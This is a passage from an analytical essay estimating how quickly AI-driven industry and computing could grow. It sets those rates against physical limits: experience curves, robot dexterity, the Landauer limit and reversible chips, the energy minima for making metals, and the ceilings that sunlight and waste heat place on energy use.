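For k = 3, output is eight times its initial level after three years, 64 times after four and a half, and 512 times after five and a quarter. The formula gives infinite output at six years. The table applies the formula to figures that Forethought cites for different industries.

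| Industry | Doublings needed to halve cost (k) | Total time (2k years) |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Robots | 1 | 2 |
| Computer hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 2 to 5 |
| Whole economy | 3 | 6 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 4 to 20 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 2 to 20 |

(If growth speeds up smoothly instead of in steps, the total time is about 1.4k years, or a little over four years for k = 3.)

The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish the underlying data. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles, which would take two to ten years in total.

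Computing's advantage over physical production looks much smaller when measured against units produced than against research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research effort, and its figures of 0.2 for Moore's law and 3 for the whole economy make computing look 15 times as quick to accelerate. Experience curves use units produced instead. A curve with exponent w halves costs after 1/w doublings of cumulative production. That is 2.3 doublings for AI chips, using the exponent of 0.44 implied by their recent growth, and 2.6 for solar modules, whose exponent is 0.38. The chip figure rests on only about three years of data, but it suggests that chips and solar panels get similar gains from each doubling.

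Computing would have a large advantage if costs fall mainly because of research, which AI can multiply without building factories, but almost none if they fall mainly because companies produce more. In data from American wartime production, experience and a trend unrelated to output explain about equal shares of the fall in costs, which suggests an advantage somewhere in between.

AI might also learn more than people do from each unit it builds. A worker who finds a faster way to fit a part has to teach colleagues, but a software update can add the method to every robot overnight. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that robots could do part of their learning in simulations. If AI cut the number of doublings needed from three to one and a half, the total time would fall from six years to three. Some lessons would still take years, such as how a bearing wears over five years of use.

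Real growth would stop far short of infinity, and construction delays alone would slow it greatly. Suppose new capital takes an average of six months to start working. Output that would otherwise double in one year would then take 16 months. Making the machines a hundred times as productive would shorten the doubling time to only seven weeks, compared with less than four days if there were no delay. Better technology could also shorten the delay, but could not eliminate it.

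Costs also fall at different rates for different products. If robots get cheaper with every doubling of production but the power stations that supply them need ten doublings to get cheaper, the power stations will eventually limit how fast an economy that needs both can grow. Output would also run into limits on energy and materials.

### What robots still lack

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that intelligence alone won't produce robots that can do all human work. Language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, but nobody has a comparable record of physical movements. Google tried to create one by having a roomful of robot arms practise around the clock, and later closed the project. Mistakes in the physical world can also cause damage, unlike a wrong answer to a maths problem.

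Robot hands are another obstacle, and better software can't fully make up for their physical limits. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 kilograms and a leading commercial hand only 4. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one recent robot hand has 94 sensors.

Engineers developing artificial skin and muscles have to make the materials and wear them out to see how long they last. If each test takes a month, a team can finish only twelve rounds a year, however clever its members are. AI could reduce the number of rounds needed by planning them better and running more tests at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much physical work slows research in general. In their model, 70% of research effort comes from thinking and 30% from physical work and equipment. If the physical part doesn't grow, thinking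 has to grow about 43% faster to sustain the same pace of discovery. This penalty is modest, but the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between thinking and physical inputs. If they were harder to substitute, the penalty would be larger and would grow over time.

A reader of the Inference Magazine article replied that AI could skip much of the research by piloting robots directly. People learn to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, and AI that surpasses them in other ways should manage it too. Surgeons already do delicate work through machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that one such system can peel a quail's egg without breaking the membrane inside, but their source is an advertisement paid for by the manufacturer.

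The reply is convincing about how robots could be controlled, but not about how many would be available. Manufacturers would still have to build them, and a surgical system is far too expensive for most factory work. Prices should fall as production grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if robots followed the same experience curve as solar panels, a 100,000-fold increase in production would make them 97.5% cheaper, so a $100,000 robot would cost about $2,500. But production would have to double almost 17 times, which would take about 17 years at one doubling a year.

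Industry can also speed up before robots match people at every task. Automating rolling mills and mining trucks doesn't require dexterous hands, and in Binder's calculations output can double several times while people still do a few of the tasks. Poor dexterity is therefore more likely to slow automation of the last tasks, such as repairs and wiring, than to prevent growth from accelerating.

### Three possible sequences

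Forethought considers three sequences plausible. In the gradual one, better software and chip designs can't sustain acceleration by themselves, so AI progress speeds up only as robots build more chip factories. Computing capacity and industry would then accelerate at about the same time.

In the bumpy sequence, AI software quickly becomes about a thousand times as efficient and then improves more slowly. That would benefit users as much as seven and a half years of hardware growing 2.5-fold a year, without any new chips. Companies might then buy fewer chips, since each task would need fewer, but the history of lighting suggests that they would find new uses and buy more. Hardware would accelerate later, as AI improved chip technology and automated production.

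In the rapid sequence, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and AI becomes able to shorten the delays in chipmaking and construction before software progress slows. But AI that can build a chip factory in months can probably build a power station in months too. Computing capacity would pull further ahead of physical production mainly if chips improved faster, because chips that do more operations per joule raise capacity without requiring more power stations.

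## What physical limits does each face?

Physics limits how many operations a chip can perform per joule, but chips are much further from their limit than steelworks and smelters are from theirs. Energy supply is also limited, and an economy that doubled every year would reach those limits in just over a decade.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information must release heat. A bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it leaves only one. This lowers the bit's entropy, a measure of disorder, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin (27 °C), the heat released is at least

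k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. The minimum energy per erasure is called the Landauer limit. Gurses reports that physicists have come close to it by resetting the position of a tiny bead between two wells, and that the heat released fell towards the limit as they worked more slowly. A colder chip could erase bits with less energy, but the refrigerator that removed its heat would use up the energy saved.

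Ordinary arithmetic constantly erases information. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of addition, where an answer of 4 could have come from 2 and 2 or from 1 and 3.

Sharma assumes that AI hardware now performs about 10¹² arithmetic operations per joule in practice. Dividing the Landauer figure by this gives 350 million, which greatly overstates the room left for improvement because one arithmetic operation takes many erasures. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that even a minimal circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers switches about 30 transistors, and a practical one may switch 3,000. (CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips.) They assume that this count grows with the square of the number's length, so a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as many switches. If each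 switch erases one bit, the Landauer limit allows 7 × 10¹⁵ to 7 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per joule, which is 5,000 to 500,000 times what the H100 achieves.

Comparing a single switch with a single erasure avoids this conversion. Gurses puts the energy of one logic-gate switch in 2023 at 0.65 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, about 230,000 times the Landauer limit. Published values for different circuits range from 11,000 to a million times the limit, and *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing low-energy circuits, uses the top of that range. On Gurses's central figure, the energy per switch, which has halved about 39 times since 1950, could halve about 18 more times before reaching the limit.

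Fast switches can't reach the Landauer limit, because thermal noise sometimes undoes a step. Making a step fail only once in 1/p attempts takes about kT × ln(1/p) of energy. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, so if a tenth of them switch in each cycle, it makes about 10¹⁹ switches a second. To fail only about once a week, it would need a p of about 10⁻²⁵, which takes about 80 times the Landauer limit per switch. A switch driven slowly enough can be reliable with less energy. Living cells work in this slower, lower-energy range. Gurses estimates that a ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins, uses about 32 times the limit for each bit of genetic instruction it carries out, but it adds only a few amino acids to a protein each second.

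### How far conventional chips can go

Ho and colleagues estimated a more practical limit by adding up the two main ways in which a conventional chip loses energy:

energy per operation = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × wire length × capacitance per unit of length × voltage²)

The second term is the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors. It has become a large part of the total because shrinking transistors doesn't reduce the capacitance of a centimetre of wire, which stayed at about 2 picofarads in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022.

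For each quantity, the team chose a range of values future engineers might achieve. Energy per switch ranged from about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, average wire length from 12.5 to 190 nanometres, and voltage from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but the team judged that correcting the resulting errors would use up the energy saved. They then drew many random combinations from these ranges. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations, or about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

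The estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. Converting between 4-bit and 16-bit operations adds more uncertainty. If energy grew only in proportion to the number of bits, the gain over the H100 would be over 800-fold. For 4-bit operations, Sharma lists about 2.5 × 10¹³ per joule on Nvidia's Rubin chip, which leaves a gain of about 190-fold, close to the original estimate. The true gain is probably larger, because Rubin's rating counts some multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The human brain is another rough check. Sharma estimates that it performs the equivalent of 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, a range that includes the 16-bit limit.

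A 207-fold gain is nearly eight doublings. If efficiency keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, chips will reach the limit about 16 years after the H100, or after 11 years if the limit is a fifth as high and 21 years if it is five times as high. In the earlier example, AI had taken all the electricity it could from other users well before then, when efficiency had risen only 17-fold.

The limit matters much more if AI speeds up chip research. When efficiency doubled every year in that example, AI took almost 24 years to use all the electricity, but chips would have had to become 13 million times as efficient by then. Conventional chips would reach the 207-fold limit in less than eight years. AI's share of electricity would then grow much faster and reach 100% after about 11 years instead of 24. Faster chip research therefore adds only a few years of rapid growth in computing, unless engineers change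 how chips work.

### Computing that can run backward

The estimate assumes that chips throw away the energy stored in each switch. A conventional chip charges a wire abruptly and later dumps the charge, which turns all the energy into heat. A reversible chip raises and lowers the voltage gradually, so it can recover and reuse most of the energy, but only if it avoids erasing information. *RENESIS* points out that erasing a bit on such a chip wastes the full switching energy, which is far more than the Landauer minimum. Reversible logic could therefore save energy long before chips approach the Landauer limit.

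Landauer thought that a computer that never erased anything would soon fill its memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer could avoid this by running the calculation forward, copying the answer, then running the calculation backward to clear the intermediate results. This takes extra steps, each of which uses some energy.

In *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) worked out how a chip with limited memory should balance erasures against reversible moves. The chip saves its state at checkpoints. Each extra checkpoint it can store doubles the length of calculation it can finish without erasing anything, but nearly triples the number of moves. For long calculations, the schedule that uses the least energy is to run a reversible block, erase one checkpoint and repeat. Suppose the chip can store four checkpoints and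 an erasure uses as much energy as eight reversible moves. The best block then advances the calculation four steps with nine moves and one erasure, which takes the energy of 17 moves, or 4.25 per step. Erasing after every step would take the energy of 9 moves per step. If an erasure uses less energy than a reversible move, the chip should erase after every step.

Reversible chips also have to run slowly, because the heat from each operation grows with speed. If heat per operation is proportional to speed, ten chips running at a tenth of full speed do the same work as one chip at full speed, and together use a tenth as much power. This suits parallel work such as AI, but saving electricity this way requires more chips.

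At recent prices that is a bad trade. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity it uses over five years at about $3,000. Suppose a reversible version cost the same and used as much electricity at full speed. Running it s times more slowly, with s times as many chips, would cost

(s × chip price) + (electricity cost ÷ s)

which is lowest when s = √(electricity cost ÷ chip price). Slowing down pays only if electricity costs more than the chip. A tenfold slowdown would add $270,000 in chips to save $2,700 in electricity. If chips cost $300 each, the best slowdown would be about threefold, and electricity use would fall by two-thirds. Reversible computing is therefore more likely to matter once chips are cheap and power is scarce, which is the reverse of the present situation.

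Chips that reuse energy are also at an early stage. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes Ice River, a test chip made by the London company Vaire Computing. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. That is a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency, which AI chips ordinarily achieve in a year. FirstPrinciples reports theoretical estimates of gains up to 4,000-fold, and says Vaire plans to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. If today's chips could eventually improve that much, efficiency could keep growing 1.4-fold a year for about 25 years instead of 16.

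### The least energy that makes a tonne of metal

Iron ore is mostly iron bound to oxygen. Separating them takes at least as much energy as the iron could release by rusting. If a furnace needed less, its owner could make iron, capture the energy released as it rusted, and end up with more energy than at the start. For pure iron oxide, this thermodynamic minimum is about 6.6 gigajoules per tonne of iron. The best blast furnaces use roughly twice as much.

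Aluminium binds oxygen more tightly, so producing it takes at least 29 gigajoules or so per tonne. The World Economic Forum puts the industry's actual use at around 70, or 2.4 times the minimum, and the best plants use closer to twice the minimum. No new smelter design can improve on those plants by more than about a factor of two, whereas chips may still improve by a factor of 200.

Other materials also have little room for efficiency gains. MIT News describes a study of five major materials by Timothy Gutowski and colleagues, who found that manufacturing as a whole could cut its energy use by only about 50%. Halving the energy per tonne would let output double once on the same energy supply. Gutowski notes that manufacturers could also switch to materials that take less energy, but that the trend has been the opposite. *Aluminum Climate Impact 2025* (Hasanbeigi and Springer, 2025) reports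 that the aluminium industry became modestly more efficient between 2000 and 2024, but output grew much faster, so total energy use rose.

Recycling avoids the chemical minimum because the oxygen has already been removed. Recycled aluminium takes only 5% of the energy needed to make new metal. But scrap comes from past production, so the faster output grows, the less scrap there is relative to demand. If aluminium products last 20 years and output grows 5.3% a year, its average since 1950, scrap can supply at most 36% of current demand. If output instead doubles every year, scrap can supply about a millionth. During an industrial explosion, nearly all metal would therefore have to come from ore, at close to today's energy use per tonne.

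### Sunlight and waste heat

Energy supply has no efficiency to run out of, but it has ceilings. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that Earth intercepts 5.47 million exajoules of sunlight a year, about 8,650 times the 633 exajoules they take as present energy use. That is 13 doublings. If energy use grows at a continuous rate r, it reaches any multiple of its present level after

years = ln(multiple) ÷ r

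The table applies this to several ceilings. The first row assumes that solar panels cover a tenth of the world's land, receive an average of about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, and turn 20% of it into electricity.

| Ceiling | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 2.1% a year | Years at 15% a year | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels on a tenth of all land | 30 | 160 | 23 | 5 |
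| Waste heat that warms Earth by 1 °C | 95 | 210 | 30 | 7 |
| All sunlight that Earth intercepts | 8,650 | 420 | 60 | 13 |
| Waste heat that boils water | 22,000 | 470 | 67 | 14 |
| The Sun's whole output | 19 trillion | 1,430 | 200 | 44 |

Nachtrieb and Smith choose 15% because data centres' electricity use has recently grown at about that rate, but the table's 15% column applies that rate to all energy use. If data centres alone grew 15% a year from today's 1.75 exajoules, they would take about 100 years to use all the sunlight that Earth intercepts, rather than 60. At the historical growth rate, the limits are centuries away. The last column is more relevant to an automated economy, and at that rate energy use would reach even the largest limit on Earth in 14 years.

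**Waste heat.** Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly redirect heat that sunlight would have produced anyway, though dark panels absorb some that pale ground would have reflected. Fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion add new heat. Earth can lose it only by getting warmer and radiating more into space. The power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so

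added heat = absorbed sunlight × [(new temperature ÷ old temperature)⁴ − 1]

Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight it intercepts and absorbs the rest, 3.8 million exajoules a year. It radiates as if its temperature were about 255 kelvin, so warming it by 1 °C would take extra heat equal to 1.6% of the absorbed sunlight, or about 60,000 exajoules a year. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, which traps heat, so the amount needed is probably nearer a third of that, or about 30 times present energy use.

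Nachtrieb and Smith set their limit at 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water. That is far too high for planning, because a few degrees of warming would seriously harm people and crops. Fuel isn't a near-term constraint if fusion works. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in the oceans holds over 20 million times the energy of all coal, oil, gas and uranium resources. At 15% growth, that would last almost 150 years, but waste heat would cause intolerable warming more than a century before it ran out.

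### Moving power and computers into space

Solar collectors in space could eventually capture much more than the sunlight that hits Earth. The Sun's total output is 31 doublings above that amount. Nachtrieb and Smith find that this adds only about 133 years of growth at 15% a year. At one doubling a year, it adds 31 years. They call building these collectors the obvious next step if AI-driven growth continues. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would profit from building them. The arithmetic of the limits doesn't depend on his employer, but the paper doesn't estimate the cost of launching the equipment or how quickly anyone could build it.

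Power beamed to Earth would still become heat there, so it would raise the limit set by sunlight but not the one set by waste heat. Computing can avoid both limits, because a data centre in orbit needs to send only its results to Earth. Most steel and cars would have to be delivered to users on Earth. Space therefore raises the limit for computing more than for most physical production.

Some companies already want to put data centres in orbit. SpaceX has applied to American regulators to launch a constellation of them for AI. Cooling them would be harder than the cold of space suggests, because heat can leave a vacuum-bound machine only as radiation. A flat radiator at 300 kelvin loses about 920 watts per square metre, counting both sides. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need at least 1.1 square kilometres of radiators, plus about 3 square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency.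 Factories on Earth would have to make all of this, at least at first, so orbital computing would still depend on physical production.

### How much computing can an energy supply support?

Sharma multiplies power by efficiency to find the most computing that different energy supplies could support. The supply levels come from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale for civilisations. In its modern form, a Type I civilisation uses about 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 500 times present human energy use, and a Type II civilisation uses a star's whole output. The table gives Sharma's results at 10¹² operations per joule, then shows the same supplies with chips 200 times as efficient. The last column assumes that computing grows 2.5-fold a year from the roughly 2 × 10²² operations per second of AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

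| Energy supply | Power (watts) | Operations per second, present efficiency | With chips 200 times as efficient | Years to reach the higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present world supply | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁷ | 13 |
| Type I | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³⁰ | 20 |
| Type II | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10³⁸ | 8 × 10⁴⁰ | 47 |

These are upper bounds because they assume that all the energy goes to computing. The first row is an especially loose bound, since converting today's primary energy into electricity loses more than half of it. Generating Type I power from fusion would also heat the planet severely. Gurses calculates that adding 10¹⁶ watts to the sunlight Earth absorbs would raise Earth's radiating temperature to about 260 kelvin, a warming of 5 °C before any feedback from water vapour.

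Sharma also estimates what the largest AI training runs would require by 2035 if they keep growing. At 3.5-fold growth a year, they would need chips about 100 times as efficient and hundreds of times more energy. At 4.2-fold, efficiency would have to rise about 1,000-fold, to 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Sharma considers both feasible with substantial but not unprecedented progress, which seems too optimistic. A 100-fold gain in nine years means 1.67-fold a year, well above the recent rate of 1.4-fold, and a 1,000-fold gain would bring efficiency to more than three times Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for 16-bit operations.

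Computing can outgrow energy supply only by taking a larger share of it or using it more efficiently, and both have limits. AI data centres could draw about 0.35% of the electricity that the world's whole energy supply could generate, so their share can rise at most 290-fold. If the efficiency of conventional chips can rise 207-fold, the ratio of computing to energy supply can rise at most about 60,000-fold while chips stay conventional. At recent growth rates, computing would reach that limit in about 12 years.

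After that, with efficiency and computing's share of power both fixed, computing capacity and energy supply must grow at the same rate. Both would double every 32 years if energy supply kept growing at its average rate since 1964, or every year if automated industry could double its power stations that often. Metal output would also grow at about the same rate as energy supply, because the energy needed per tonne could hardly fall any further.
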